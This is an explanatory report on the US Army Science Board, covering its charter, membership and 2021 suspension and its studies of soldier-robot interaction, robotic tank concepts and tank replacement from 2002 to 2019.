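# The Army Science Board on Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy and Human-Machine Teaming

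## What the Army Science Board is and how it produces advice

The Army Science Board is a committee of outside experts that advises the leaders of the US Army on science, technology, manufacturing, logistics and how the Army buys its equipment. Its members are volunteers from industry, universities, think tanks and the upper ranks of the retired military. Army leaders give the board a question, a group of members studies it, and the full board votes on what to recommend. The Army does not have to follow the recommendations. Since at least 2002, some questions have been about robots and how soldiers work with them, and since 2019 several have been about artificial intelligence.

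The Army Science Board has its origins in the Korean War. In 1951 Secretary of the Army Frank Pace chose ten scientists and industrialists as advisers without setting up a formal committee. Three years later a House committee complained that the Army was making poor use of them. The Army responded by planning a permanent charter and a larger membership, and the 25-member Army Scientific Advisory Panel first met on 16 and 17 November 1954. The Army Science Board replaced the panel in 1977.

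### The law it works under

Because its members include people from outside government, the board comes under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a 1972 law that governs how such committees advise the executive branch. Each committee needs a charter, which expires after two years unless the department renews it. The *Science, Technology and Innovation Board Charter* of the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025) includes this rule for another Pentagon committee under the same Act. The Army board's charter was renewed in May of 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2026.

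No statute requires the board to exist. The U.S. Army's *Army Federal Advisory Committee Management Program* page lists seven committees, five of which are required by law. The other two, the science board and a committee on education, are "discretionary", which means the department chose to create them and can let them lapse.

FACA and the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 make open meetings the default. The department has to announce a meeting 15 days ahead in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, and it may close a session only under one of the Sunshine Act's exemptions. The Federal Register's *U.S. Army Science Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2020) describes how the public could take part in a meeting on 5 January 2021. Members of the public could reserve a seat, show a photo ID and watch. Anyone could send a written statement,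 though the board might not consider it in time if it arrived less than ten days before the meeting. Members of the public could speak only by invitation, at a future meeting.

The 15-day notice requirement can also be waived. In the Federal Register's *U.S. Army Science Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2021), the department cancelled that same January meeting and waived the notice period. The cancellation was published on 6 January, a day after the meeting would have taken place. In 2025, notice of a meeting again seems to have appeared after the scheduled date. PolicyRisk's *Army skips notice for secret science board vote on combat readiness* (2025), a summary of a federal notice, describes a partly closed meeting on 30 January 2025 to vote on two studies, with the notice period waived. The publication date was 3 February.

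The members reach their own conclusions, but a federal employee, the Designated Federal Officer, runs the procedure. Under the sister board's charter, this officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and must attend the whole meeting. The Army board's officer is Ellen Holthoff, according to the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2026).

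### Members and money

The fullest official description of the membership is in the Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2024). Formally the board advises the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense, through the Secretary of the Army. It may have no more than 20 members, all "eminent authorities" in fields that run from science and manufacturing to ecology and anthropology. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense appoints them, not the Army. A term lasts one to four years, with a renewal each year, and without special approval nobody may serve more than two terms in a row or sit on more than two of the department's committees at once. (Some older descriptions of the board give three-year terms and 20 extra non-voting members. Neither appears in the recent notices.)

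Members get travel costs and a daily allowance but no pay. Those who do not already work for the government become "special government employees", which makes them subject to federal ethics rules. All members must give their own best judgement, free of conflicts of interest, and may not represent any particular point of view. This rule matters because the board advises on buying weapons and recruits partly from industry.

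The trade publication Inside Defense reported that the board gained 20 new members at once during the Biden administration, enough to fill every seat under the cap. Army Secretary Christine Wormuth nominated them and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved them. Michael Williamson, a retired lieutenant general, became chair, and Katharina McFarland, a former assistant secretary of defense for acquisition, became vice chair. The others included Peter Chiarelli, a former Army vice chief of staff, and the defense analysts Andrew Krepinevich and Thomas Mahnken. Terms are short, so the roster may have changed by late 2026, and Williamson may no longer be chair.

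Govly's *Renewal of U.S. Army Science Board Federal Advisory Committee* (2026), a commercial summary of the latest renewal notice, puts the board's cost at about $3.3 million a year. Its sister board at the Pentagon can have up to 40 members and costs an estimated $7.1 million, so the two cost about the same per seat. Govly also lists the Army board's subcommittees, which cover basic sciences, medical operations, weapons systems, intelligence, the environment, systems engineering, and "C5ISR and digital technologies". C5ISR includes command, communications, computing, cyber operations and surveillance. None of the listed subcommittees is specifically for artificial intelligence.

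### How a study runs

A study starts with its terms of reference, the letter in which Army leaders set the questions. The Department of Defense's January 2021 memorandum *DoD Advisory Committees* requires written terms for all committee work unless a statute or the President provides otherwise. A study also has a sponsor, usually a senior official or command with a stake in the answer. Members of the board then form a study panel, often with consultants who know the subject.

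The panel spends the following months on briefings and visits, mostly to Army commands, laboratories and contractors. It usually runs no experiments, so its evidence is largely what others choose to show it. The whole board also meets during this period. In September 2023 the board's website listed four plenary sessions for that year: Orlando in the winter, Aberdeen Proving Ground (an Army research and test site in Maryland) in the spring, Irvine in California for eleven days in July, and Arlington in the autumn.

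A panel's findings become the board's advice when the board's members have deliberated and voted on them. Under the charter of the Pentagon's sister board, a subcommittee reports only to the full board, and its members may not brief the department directly. The Army board works under the same Act and department policies, so the same restrictions presumably apply to its panels.

That vote can be quick. The Federal Register agenda for the January 2021 meeting set aside ninety minutes for a single study, including the presentation. That is enough time to question a panel's reasoning but hardly enough to redo it. Members discuss some items without voting on them. Inside Defense reported that at a meeting at Army Futures Command in Austin, members were to vote on a study of manned-unmanned teaming one day and discuss a review of the Army's science and technology portfolio the next.

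A study's contents determine whether anyone outside the government sees it. According to Inside Defense, the board had four studies before it on 20 July 2023, near the end of the Irvine session. Two were for open session. A study of whether the Army could fight and win on a nuclear battlefield was classified, so the board took it up in closed session. A study of how fast industry could raise production was not classified, but the board closed that session too because the study contained "controlled unclassified information", material that is not secret but that law or policy keeps out of general circulation. Closed sessions have also kept some of the board's recent work on AI from the public.

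The Army has no obligation to follow the board's recommendations. The Pentagon's advisory boards have no decision-making powers, as Air & Space Forces Magazine has noted. Under the sister board's charter, the official who receives the advice "may act upon" it.

### The suspension of 2021

On 30 January 2021, eight days after his confirmation as Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin halted the work of all the department's advisory committees and ordered a "zero-based review", in which every committee had to justify its existence from scratch. He wrote in his memorandum that the department had to be sure each committee was still of value, and that it wanted their efforts aligned with its most pressing strategic priorities. The office that sponsored each committee had to write a business case for it and consider whether merging it with other committees made sense. Nobody could set up or renew a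 committee in the meantime without approval from Austin or the deputy secretary.

Austin also had political reasons. Pentagon officials told reporters that he had taken into account the scale and "frenetic" quality of certain last-minute nominations by the Trump administration, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Warren Applauds Secretary Austin’s Decision to Suspend Dozens of Pentagon Advisory Boards* (2021), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, recounts that the acting defense secretary, Christopher Miller, fired nine people from the Defense Business Board in the administration's final days. None of these complaints concerned the Army Science Board, which appears to have been caught up in a general clear-out.

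The board still lost its members. Its entry, number 38 on the list attached to the memorandum, required them to conclude their service by 16 February and the Army to submit the board's business case by 30 April. A few boards kept some or all of their members because the Secretary of Defense had no power to appoint or remove them, but the secretary has the power to fill every seat on the Army Science Board. Across the department, "several hundred" advisers lost their positions. A spokesperson later confirmed that the Pentagon had not kept an exact count.

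In September 2021 a Pentagon release, *DoD Advisory Committees Approved for Resumption of Operations* (2021), named the Army Science Board among the first 16 committees cleared to resume work. By December, 27 had been cleared and up to a dozen others were still waiting. Committees could still face delays after clearance. Austin decided in August 2021 to keep the Defense Advisory Committee on Women in the Services (DACOWITS), but according to DACOWITS's *Suspension of Work* (2022), it could resume only after the department amended the committee's charter and appointed new members. ExecutiveGov reported that the Air Force's scientific advisory board waited 13 months to restart.

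The next firm date for the Army board is May 2022, when the department renewed its charter. The Federal Register's *Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) describes a somewhat narrower job than the last notice before the suspension, the Federal Register's *Charter Renewal of Department of Defense Federal Advisory Committees* (2020). The 2020 notice covered environmental and water questions for the Army Corps of Engineers, plus any other matter the Secretary of the Army chose to raise. The 2022 notice omits both, although the board's website still listed an environmental subcommittee in 2023. The 2024 renewal repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly.

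The report most likely to have been delayed by the suspension is the armoured vehicle study, which members were due to vote on in January 2021 and which the board presented only in July 2023. The suspension cannot explain the cancelled vote, which came 25 days before Austin's memorandum, but it could well explain much of the wait afterwards, because the board had no members left to vote from mid-February 2021. This link is a reasonable guess but is undocumented. The cancellation notice gives no reason, and Inside Defense did not attribute the delay to anything when it reported on the 2023 session.

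### Renewal in a year of mergers

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced it was merging its two best-known technology boards. The Defense Science Board had mostly written reports for military leaders and Congress on specific problems, such as testing reform. The Defense Innovation Board, created in 2016, had brought in technology and finance figures such as Eric Schmidt and Michael Bloomberg. Their successor is the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, the sister committee whose charter dates from 25 February 2026. It had 33 appointments by May. The Department of War described the aim as "one voice for innovation" in place of competing recommendations.

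The Army Science Board was not part of the merger. On 8 May 2026 the department published a separate notice renewing it as a discretionary committee. According to Govly's summary of that notice, the emphasis has shifted towards rapid innovation, acquisition reform and emerging technologies, which is similar to the language of the new Pentagon board. An argument against overlapping advisers could easily have applied to the Army's board too, and the question will come up again in 2028 under the two-year cycle.

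### Autonomy, control and teaming

Autonomy is the independence that people grant a machine to carry out a task within set limits. It comes in degrees, and it applies to a particular task more than to the machine as a whole. The same vehicle might have a lot of autonomy for driving on an empty road and none for firing a gun.

Teleoperation is continuous remote control of a machine by a person, such as a soldier steering a small robot using its video feed. Under supervisory control, the machine handles routine parts of the task, such as keeping to a track, and a person directs it and takes over when needed. A teleoperated vehicle needs an operator's attention all the time, but one person may be able to supervise several machines if they seldom need help.

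In human-machine teaming, people and machines share a task, and the machine does some of its work without waiting for a command. For example, a robot might scout ahead of a patrol and report what it finds without being prompted.

### How to tell whether the Army listened

The Army does not have to follow the board's advice, so each study raises the question of uptake, or whether the Army acts on its recommendations. The best evidence of uptake is a document in which the Army credits the board, such as an order, a budget request or a statement by the official in charge. The next best is an action that matches the details of a recommendation and follows soon after it. If the board recommends robots and the Army later buys robots, that alone is weak evidence.

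It is weak because Army leaders choose the questions and tend to ask about things they already plan to act on. The panel then learns much of what it knows from the offices that run the programmes. A recommendation can therefore repeat a plan the Army already had, in which case the purchase that follows would have happened anyway.

It is also possible to underestimate the Army Science Board's influence. An official can pick up an idea in a closed session and never mention its source, and outsiders can't compare a restricted report with what the Army later did. A lack of credit is therefore only weak evidence against the board's influence. The Defense Innovation Board's influence is easier to trace. The Pentagon adopted its ethics principles for military AI, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026),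 and principles are much easier to recognise in later policy than advice on how to design a vehicle or organise a unit.

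## The 2002 review of how soldiers and robots work together

In the late 1990s the Army wanted a force that was light enough to deploy quickly but could still fight and survive like one built around heavy tanks. The board's 1999 summer study proposed splitting the tank's guns, sensors and protection among networked ground and air vehicles, each weighing less than 20 tons. *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues* (Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues, 2002) compares this "ensemble" to a Navy battle group, where the carrier leaves submarine hunting to other ships. Most of the vehicles would be unmanned, and these would have to be largely autonomous because a few soldiers would control the whole group.

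James Albus, a roboticist at the government's standards institute, had described a similar "swarm" at the start of the 1980s, and Herbert Dobbs, a retired Army colonel, published his own version in 1993. The board had been slow to take up the idea. Its tank modernisation study of 1995 to 1998 discussed robotic vehicles only in an appendix.

By 2000 the Army had a programme that fitted the ensemble. Future Combat Systems, begun with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, was to be a networked family of manned and unmanned vehicles. The board assessed the concept in its next summer study. Braddock, Brauner and colleagues (2001), in *Technical and Tactical Opportunities for Revolutionary Advances in Rapidly Deployable Joint Ground Forces*, found no "show-stoppers". They judged that robots able to follow another vehicle would be ready for engineering development in 2006, but autonomous ones not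 until 2015 to 2025. In the 2001 summer study, *The Objective Force Soldier/Soldier Team*, Douglas, Downing and colleagues (2001) listed a "Robotic Mule" among the technologies that could help soldiers on foot. If robots were going to need help from soldiers for many years, the Army needed to work out how soldiers would give it.

### The question and the panel

Kenneth Oscar, the Army's acting assistant secretary for acquisition, logistics and technology, sponsored the study and put that question to the board. He envisioned robots as expendable sensors, resupply vehicles, radio relays and possibly weapons, including "robotic wingmen". In his terms of reference, he asked the panel to examine research at the Army, DARPA, the Navy, the Air Force and NASA, project the technology to 2015-2020 and find the gaps, check what industry could already supply, and propose affordable ways to fill the remaining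 gaps. He also wrote that completely autonomous robots were unlikely until about 2020, so soldiers would have to teleoperate or supervise the machines, which became the study's central premise.

Prasanna Mulgaonkar of SRI International, a research institute in California, chaired the panel, with Dobbs as co-chair. Its members attended 13 sets of briefings and demonstrations between 31 August 2001 and 28 March 2002. They went to Fort Knox, watched a mine-clearing robot at Fort Leonard Wood, and heard from DARPA, two NASA centres and Sandia National Laboratories. Oscar had wanted the study finished by November 2001, but the report is dated September 2002.

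The panel reviewed SRI, among other places, and the study's staff assistant, Patrick Eicker, came from Sandia. The report carries the standard statement that no conflicts of interest became apparent. There is little sign that the panel favoured either organisation. It wrote that nobody could tell whether SRI's speech-and-gesture interface or Sandia's eye-tracker was useful, because neither had a real application.

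### A robot that could drive but not ask for help well

Demo III, an Army Research Laboratory programme, impressed the panel most. Its experimental vehicle could drive across country to a point, gather information and find its way back. The panel called two years of progress in the vehicle's ability to sense and interpret terrain "remarkable". However, it put the vehicle's cross-country speed at only 10 miles an hour by day and 5 by night, while Future Combat Systems might need 40 and 25.

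When the vehicle got stuck, it was supposed to switch to teleoperation after three failed attempts to work out a path, but the interface had no effective way to teleoperate it. People had to follow in a chase vehicle and steer the robot by watching it directly. The engineers had put much more work into the driving than into handing control to a person.

This is why the panel widened its subject from "interfaces", the screens and controls, to "interactions", what the person and the robot need from each other. It argued that designers should first settle the mission, the terrain and the robot's abilities, then define the interactions these require, and only then build the controls. It rated robots on a scale from 0, for plain remote control, to 10, for a group of machines acting on its own. The Army's fielded mine-clearing vehicles sat at 0 and Demo III at 3 or 4. The panel also described three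 forms of control, using "telemanagement" for what is essentially supervisory control:

| Form of control | What the soldier does | Vehicles per soldier | Example in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Watches the vehicle directly and steers it | Usually one | Panther and Mini-Flail mine clearers |
| Teleoperation | Steers through the vehicle's cameras and other sensors | Usually one | Man-Portable Remote System |
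| Telemanagement | Sets a task and steps in when needed | Possibly several | Demo III, in rudimentary form |

A soldier's work does not fall steadily as a robot becomes more autonomous. Robots with a middling level of autonomy are difficult because they cope well enough to be left alone but not reliably enough to be trusted. When one stops, a soldier who has been busy elsewhere must work out where it is, why it stopped and how to get it moving again. The panel drew a curve of workload against autonomy and noted on it that nobody knew its exact shape.

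Figures in the report show how heavy the load could be. A chart from the Army's follower-robot programme gives a baseline of six operator interventions per kilometre at 15 kilometres an hour across country, or one every 40 seconds. The programme was aiming for one per kilometre at 40 kilometres an hour, or one every 90 seconds. The panel hoped that a single soldier might someday control perhaps four robots, which together would need help about every 22 seconds at the target rate.

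According to the report's appendix of lessons learned, pilots who often hear false low-altitude alarms learn to ignore them, and may then ignore a real one. A soldier handling a request every 22 seconds could easily do the same.

The panel was cautious about the four-robot figure. Air traffic controllers manage dozens of aircraft by imposing order on the airspace, which an army can't do on a battlefield. A commander usually directs three to five subordinates, and the panel doubted that anyone could direct many more robots than that, even if the robots were as capable as people.

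### Nobody was measuring

Mulgaonkar and colleagues found that almost every project had invented its own controls. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory alone showed them three different interfaces. Demo III and an Army crew-station project shared some contractors but had different controls. Nobody had run experiments on the Demo III interface, so there were no lessons to pass on. The panel summarized the problem as engineers building interfaces for engineers. There were no agreed measures of whether the interfaces worked.

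Ground robots also had no sponsor in the Army, unlike tanks, trucks and aircraft. The board would repeat this complaint in 2016. Few soldiers had used the new machines, so there was little pressure from the field to improve them.

A panel that sees a dozen programmes in seven months can notice duplication that no single programme office would look for. Visits and briefings are weaker evidence for the claim that "no existing programs" approached the problem systematically, because that depends on having looked in the right places. The Army Research Laboratory's human-factors directorate doesn't appear on the schedule of visits, although an official from the laboratory advised the panel. The finding has some outside support, since a workshop held by DARPA and the National Science Foundation had also called for common measures and focused experiments.

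Only trials with soldiers, not more briefings, could have shown which interface was best or how much harm a bad one would do.

### Borrowed disasters

To show the possible consequences of neglect, the panel turned to accidents in other fields. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but operators believed it was shut because of an indicator light that showed only that the system had sent a command to close it. About two hours passed before a newly arrived operator realised what was wrong. A soldier operating a robotic vehicle out of sight depends on the display, and could be misled in the same way if it confirms an order to turn but the vehicle has not turned.

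The USS Vincennes is a less relevant example. In 1988 the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner after a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, when it was actually climbing. In its executive summary, the panel blames a lack of rigour in designing the interaction between people and complex systems, but its appendix puts much more weight on stress and expectation. The Navy had warned its crews to expect an Iranian attack around Independence Day, an Iranian fighter had just taken off from the same area, and two other crew members agreed with the mistaken report. A clearer display might have helped, but the crew saw what they expected to see. The incident is a serious warning about armed robots whose targets a person must confirm, but it has little bearing on how to drive a robot across a field.

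The report's closest parallel is probably the 1972 airliner crash in the Florida Everglades. All three flight crew members were busy with a faulty landing-gear light, and none noticed that the autopilot had disengaged. Supervising a robot that is usually reliable makes that kind of lapse more likely.

The panel picked known failures, so these cases show that poor design can contribute to disaster but not how often it does. The savings that the panel attributed to good design also deserve some caution, because several come from a presidential address to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the professional body for people who do this work.

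### What the panel asked for

The panel wanted soldiers to start using robots before the robots were finished. It asked the Army's training command and Fort Knox to write an "operational architecture", in effect a plan for how units would use and control robots, and to test it through hands-on use. The National Guard or the troops who play the enemy at the National Training Center could try the machines. The panel suggested a small production run of Demo III scout robots, at an estimated $370,000 each, with continual upgrades as soldiers reported back.

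The 2002 review called for the Army Research Laboratory to lead a research programme on human-robot interaction. Researchers would identify the combat tasks that would benefit most from robots, match a form of control to each, and turn the results into design guidance.

The panel's request concerning Future Combat Systems differs between the executive summary and the detailed recommendations. In the summary, the panel urges the Army to insist that the programme's first block include follower robots with significant autonomy, and scout robots for limited environments. In the detailed recommendations, it mentions that such robots were feasible but asks only for a human-robot interaction architecture in time for the programme's next major decision, a request that an official could have met with a document and no robots.

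### A second look at the same machines

In the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002), a National Academies committee working at almost the same time as the board agreed with much of its diagnosis. The committee found that separate programmes did not form a coherent effort, that the user community had not set useful requirements, and that most robot controls were demanding to operate and had not been validated for human factors. It recommended a single programme manager to act as the Army's advocate for ground robots.

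The board's panel and the council's committee differed widely on robot perception. The panel thought that robots like Demo III's could already carry out surveillance over rolling terrain. The committee found no evidence that perception could support a militarily useful cross-country drive at tactical speed in combat. It added that nobody had evaluated off-road perception in unknown terrain, in bad weather or at night, which casts doubt on the panel's figure of 5 miles an hour at night. The two judgements can both be true, because the panel was describing easier conditions. But the panel was also recommending that the Army build robots into its main modernisation programme, and the committee's harder test is more relevant to that decision.

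They also differed on staffing. The panel hoped for four robots per soldier. Without progress in key technologies, the committee expected each ground robot to need four or more people to operate and maintain it, and it did not expect the ratio to approach one to one before 2025. The committee's inclusion of maintenance explains part of the difference, but the difference is still very large.

This check was not fully independent, because the committee and the board's panel heard from several of the same people. According to the National Academies Press' *Meetings and Activities*, Eicker, Albus and several others who briefed the panel also briefed the committee, as did Joe Braddock, a co-chair of the board's 2000 study. The National Research Council also cites that study. The committee and the panel visited the Demo III site at Fort Indiantown Gap in the same week. Their agreement about the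 missing advocate may therefore partly reflect a complaint both heard from the same people. Their disagreement over perception is more informative, because they reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. Some of the panel's members had followed this line of work for 20 years and were, in their own words, amazed by it.

### What became of the advice

The evidence of uptake is stronger for the research recommendation. The panel had suggested that the Army Research Laboratory's human-factors directorate lead the research, and Haas, Pillalamarri and Jacobson later wrote a report for that directorate on robot operators' performance and promising interface designs. The laboratory also sponsored a review of the wider literature by a contractor and the University of South Florida. Both match what the panel asked for, but the directorate would have been the obvious place for such work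 even without the board's recommendation.

Interest was also growing outside the Army. The National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises a workshop on the same problem. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Kaber and colleagues tried to supply the shared measures that the panel had found lacking. Their co-author Jean Scholtz had briefed the panel on the subject in December 2001, so on this point the board was probably repeating an idea that researchers already held.

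The plans for Future Combat Systems later included ground robots, including an Armed Robotic Vehicle, a small robot for soldiers on foot, and a load carrier called the MULE. These resemble what the panel wanted, but the programme's lead contractor had already drawn up concepts with scout robots and robotic mules while the panel was at work.

The larger robots never reached the field. The Army dropped the Armed Robotic Vehicle from Future Combat Systems in 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the programme in 2009, and the Army had ended the MULE by 2011. The small robot outlasted the programme, and the Army bought it in modest numbers. Soldiers carried it in a pack and drove it mostly by teleoperation, so it needed less of the kind of supervision the panel had wanted the Army to study than the larger robots did.

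## The 2016 robot concepts, the later tank studies and the Army's response

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan gave the Army the experience with robots that it had lacked in 2002. Soldiers used remotely driven vehicles to inspect and destroy roadside bombs, and the military flew drones first for surveillance and later for attack. Nearly all these machines still needed close human control, and the Army had few plans for more independent ones. The Secretary of the Army asked the board what such robots could do for Army units and how to design them. The Army's training command sponsored the study, and Mike Heinz chaired the panel. The board unanimously adopted the panel's findings at a public session on 28 July 2016 and published them the following January as *Robotic and Autonomous Systems of Systems Architecture* (2017).

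### Autonomy without levels

The 2002 panel had rated robots on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 2016 panel rejected fixed levels and described autonomy as a continuous spectrum. A task such as scouting a road involves many "cognitive functions", meaning pieces of analysis, planning or decision-making, and each can be assigned to the operator or the machine.

The panel used the term "dynamic autonomy" to mean that these assignments, and the limits on what the machine may do, can change during a mission. For example, a commander might let a vehicle choose its own route over empty ground but take back control of the route near a village. By the panel's definition, a robot always works within rules that people have set, but a real machine could still break them.

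The panel also sorted functions along three dimensions:

- **Physical or digital.** Some functions move a vehicle or fire a weapon, while others process information or radio signals.
- **Rules or machine learning.** Rule-based software normally gives the same result from the same input. Software that keeps learning may not.
- **Tool or partner.** A tool does what its operator directs. A partner shares the soldiers' understanding of the situation and acts independently towards the same goal.

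The Army's robots in 2016 were mostly rule-based tools. A typical function was returning to base after losing the control link.

The panel expected the Army to hand digital functions over to software well before lethal ones. People are too slow for some digital work, such as choosing almost instantly how to respond to an unfamiliar radar signal. Mistakes in the physical world are also more likely to hurt soldiers or civilians. The Army could therefore learn how far to trust the software in digital work and harmless physical tasks before using it in more dangerous ones.

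The boundary between digital and lethal functions is less clear than this suggests. The panel counted automated target recognition as digital, but a false match could lead a soldier to fire on the wrong vehicle. The panel also described the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons in two ways, once as human-in-the-loop control and once by quoting the directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's wording is looser because it does not require a person to approve every shot.

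### Two machines on paper

The panel first sketched uses for robots in each of the Army's six "warfighting functions": intelligence, command, movement, fires (mainly artillery and missiles), protection and supply. Software might pick out the drone footage most worth an analyst's time, small drones might look inside buildings for a squad, and driverless trucks might follow a crewed one in a convoy. The panel then chose one ground vehicle and one aircraft and worked out a specific design for each on paper, called a point design, to test whether the general concept was feasible.

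The panel set both designs against a heavily armed enemy with modern tanks and air defences, where it thought crewed forces would struggle most. The two cases therefore show robots where they are most attractive, and may not be typical. The panel called supply convoys an "ideal application" with well-proven technology, but it did not produce a point design for them.

The ground vehicle was a robotic tank. The Army's main tank, the M1A2 Abrams, weighed nearly 80 tons, so a C-17 transport aircraft could carry only one and many bridges could not support it. Brigades built around the Stryker, a lighter wheeled vehicle, could deploy faster but lacked the firepower to face large numbers of tanks. The panel wanted to give these brigades a tank's gun on a vehicle lighter than the Abrams.

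Taking out the crew made this possible. People need space inside a vehicle, and that space needs armour around it. They also need a tolerable ride, protection from chemical and nuclear contamination, and shelter from the shock of the gun. Without a crew, designers could make the vehicle about a third smaller as a target and accept thinner armour. TARDEC, the Army's research centre for tanks and other vehicles, drew up a 25-ton-class design for the panel with:

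- the firepower of an M1A2, from a 120-millimetre gun with 36 rounds
- the protection of a Bradley, a tracked infantry vehicle much lighter than a tank
- at least the deployability and manoeuvrability of a Stryker
- an expected price of $2 million to $3 million.

In the panel's scenario, the operators stay behind in Strykers while the robots advance towards hidden enemy tanks. If the enemy fires on one robot, another automatically swings its gun towards the source, and a person decides whether to shoot.

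The Army Science Board paired two robots with two Strykers. Each Stryker would carry a driver and a gunner to operate one robot, and trials might show that a commander was needed too. An Abrams has a crew of four, so the design does more to protect operators than to reduce their number. The Army would also have to fuel, maintain and defend the control vehicles, which are not included in the 25 tons or the price.

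The second point design was a small drone, cheap enough to lose. Soldiers could swap its payloads, which included cameras, jammers, decoys and weapons, to suit the mission. Its main purpose in the study was to help Army helicopters survive near enemy air defences. The panel set an ambitious cost goal of $100,000 each in high-volume production. Drones of about the right size already existed, so this design was a smaller step from existing technology than the tank.

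### What the designs could prove

TARDEC's design was good evidence that engineers could fit a tank gun to a 25-ton vehicle if they left out the crew. It could not show how well a gunner would find targets over a video link, how often the vehicle would get stuck, or how many robots a brigade would lose in battle.

The radio link was probably the greatest uncertainty, because the first version of the tank would be teleoperated and the enemy would be able to jam communications. The panel acknowledged that a commander who lost contact might not know the vehicle's state. More autonomy would reduce the dependence on the link, but the panel had argued for starting soon because the tank did not need advanced autonomy at first.

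The board's 2016 design was less than half the weight of the Abrams, but nobody had built or tested the vehicle, and its price was only what the panel expected of something smaller and simpler. Later writers have described the design as stronger evidence than it was. CSIS's *Divesting the Past to Secure Tomorrow’s Battlefield*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, argues that unmanned vehicles can match the Abrams's firepower at less than half its weight and cost, as the board "demonstrated in 2016". Colonel Benjamin Fernandes, who co-wrote the commentary, appears to be the Ben Fernandes who helped manage the 2016 study.

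The panel proposed a "campaign of learning" to find out whether the concept worked. The Army would first try out the tactics and radio links with stand-in vehicles, then mount the gun on an existing chassis such as a Bradley's. It would build a complete robotic tank only in the last phase.

### Why the Army was holding back

The panel believed that both machines could use mature technology, so it asked why the Army was not buying anything like them. It blamed a lack of advocacy among Army leaders and gave three causes. Authority over robots was divided, much as the 2002 panel had found. Money for a new robot would have to come from existing programmes of record (those with their own approved requirements and budget lines), which had strong defenders. Leaders also doubted that robots would deliver what their supporters promised.

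That distrust may have been reasonable. The panel found that a single robot generally needed several skilled soldiers to operate and maintain it, and conceded that "unmanned" seemed to be a misnomer. It expected greater autonomy to reduce the number of soldiers needed, but this was a forecast, and leaders could see the existing machines.

The panel made two recommendations. The first was that the Army's chief of staff issue an order to launch the campaign of learning, start more advanced designs of the tank and the drone, set up a committee to write requirements, and name a central advocate for robotics. The second was that the Army's acquisition chief work with the other services on a common, modular software structure, so that any developer's improvements could go into robots already in service. The acquisition chief would also develop a detailed simulator for designing and testing robots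 and training their operators.

### Trust and testing

The Army Science Board found that policymakers, senior leaders and soldiers meant different things by "trust". Policymakers feared uncontrolled "killer robots", and the panel proposed human supervision and firm limits in response. Senior leaders suspected that glossy brochures exaggerated what robots could do, so they needed to see results from exercises. Soldiers wanted to know that a robot would behave predictably and not harm them, so the panel wanted controls that showed the robot's condition and how it perceived its surroundings.

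The panel wrote of "calibrating" trust, or matching it to what the machine can do. But it also called building leaders' trust the most important purpose of the campaign of learning. These aims can conflict, because people who run a trial to win over sceptics have a reason to make it easy. The panel's insistence on a "willingness to fail" partly guards against this.

Nobody can test an adaptive machine in every situation it might meet, so the panel suggested testing robots the way engineers test a new combat aircraft. The engineers first build a simulation, and the pilots train on it. The first flights are straight and level. After each flight the engineers compare the data with the simulation, correct the aircraft and the model, and allow slightly harder flying. By the end they have flown in only some of the demanding conditions, but they trust the simulation to predict the rest. The panel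 called the equivalent for robots "clearing the trust envelope".

Loosening the limits gradually is sensible for almost any new machine, but relying on the simulation for conditions nobody has tested is harder to justify. Engineers understand the physics of flight well, whereas software that has learned from examples can react very differently to a small change in a scene. The panel also wanted the Army to keep adding modules from outside developers without putting each one through the original contractor's costly retesting, but a new module could change behaviour that earlier tests had covered.

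### The crewed tank studies

In January 2019 Army Secretary Mark Esper requested an Army Science Board study to inform a decision on replacing the M1. James Tegnelia chaired the panel, and Michael Williamson, who later chaired the board, was a member. Board members unanimously adopted the study, *An Independent Assessment of the Next Generation Armor/Anti-Armor Strategy*, that July.

This panel had more analysis to work with than the one in 2016. Army engineers mapped where an M1 could drive in parts of Latvia and Lithuania, and found that wet ground could cut its cross-country speed to 5 kilometres an hour or less. The latest M1 was too heavy at combat weight for the Army's tank transporters, and it averaged only about 200 miles between failures.

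TARDEC, by then renamed the Ground Vehicle Systems Center, drew up two crewed replacements, one of about 40 tons for two soldiers and one of about 50 tons for three. Army analysts simulated battles against Russian T-90 tanks. US forces with current tanks lost more vehicles than they destroyed, while the new concepts improved that ratio roughly tenfold in some scenarios. The detailed results are in a classified annex.

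The tenfold figure depends on technologies that the panel assumed would be ready by 2028. The analysts used the T-90 because they lacked data on Russia's newer T-14. They also left artillery out of their modelling of battalion and brigade attacks, although the panel feared that long-range fire would destroy M1 formations before they came within range of enemy tanks.

The panel also argued that tanks had destroyed more tanks in the fighting in eastern Ukraine than other anti-armour weapons had. It heard about the lessons of that war from Philip Karber and Joseph Braddock of the Potomac Foundation. Braddock had co-chaired the board's 2000 study and was also a consultant to the panel, so theirs was not an entirely outside view. The panel's argument also predates Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, which has given armies much more evidence about drones and tanks.

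The panel treated whether the new vehicle needed a crew as outside the scope of this phase, and it left unmanned vehicles to a second phase for lack of time. It had reviewed the 2016 report but did not compare the robotic tank with the crewed concepts. In any case, the Army's combat models could barely represent robots working alongside crewed units.

The Army Science Board still included robots in its plan, proposing a testbed for "robotic servant vehicles" that would accompany crewed tanks and follow commands without an operator steering them by joystick. The Board wanted to avoid the constant control that the first version of the 2016 tank would have needed.

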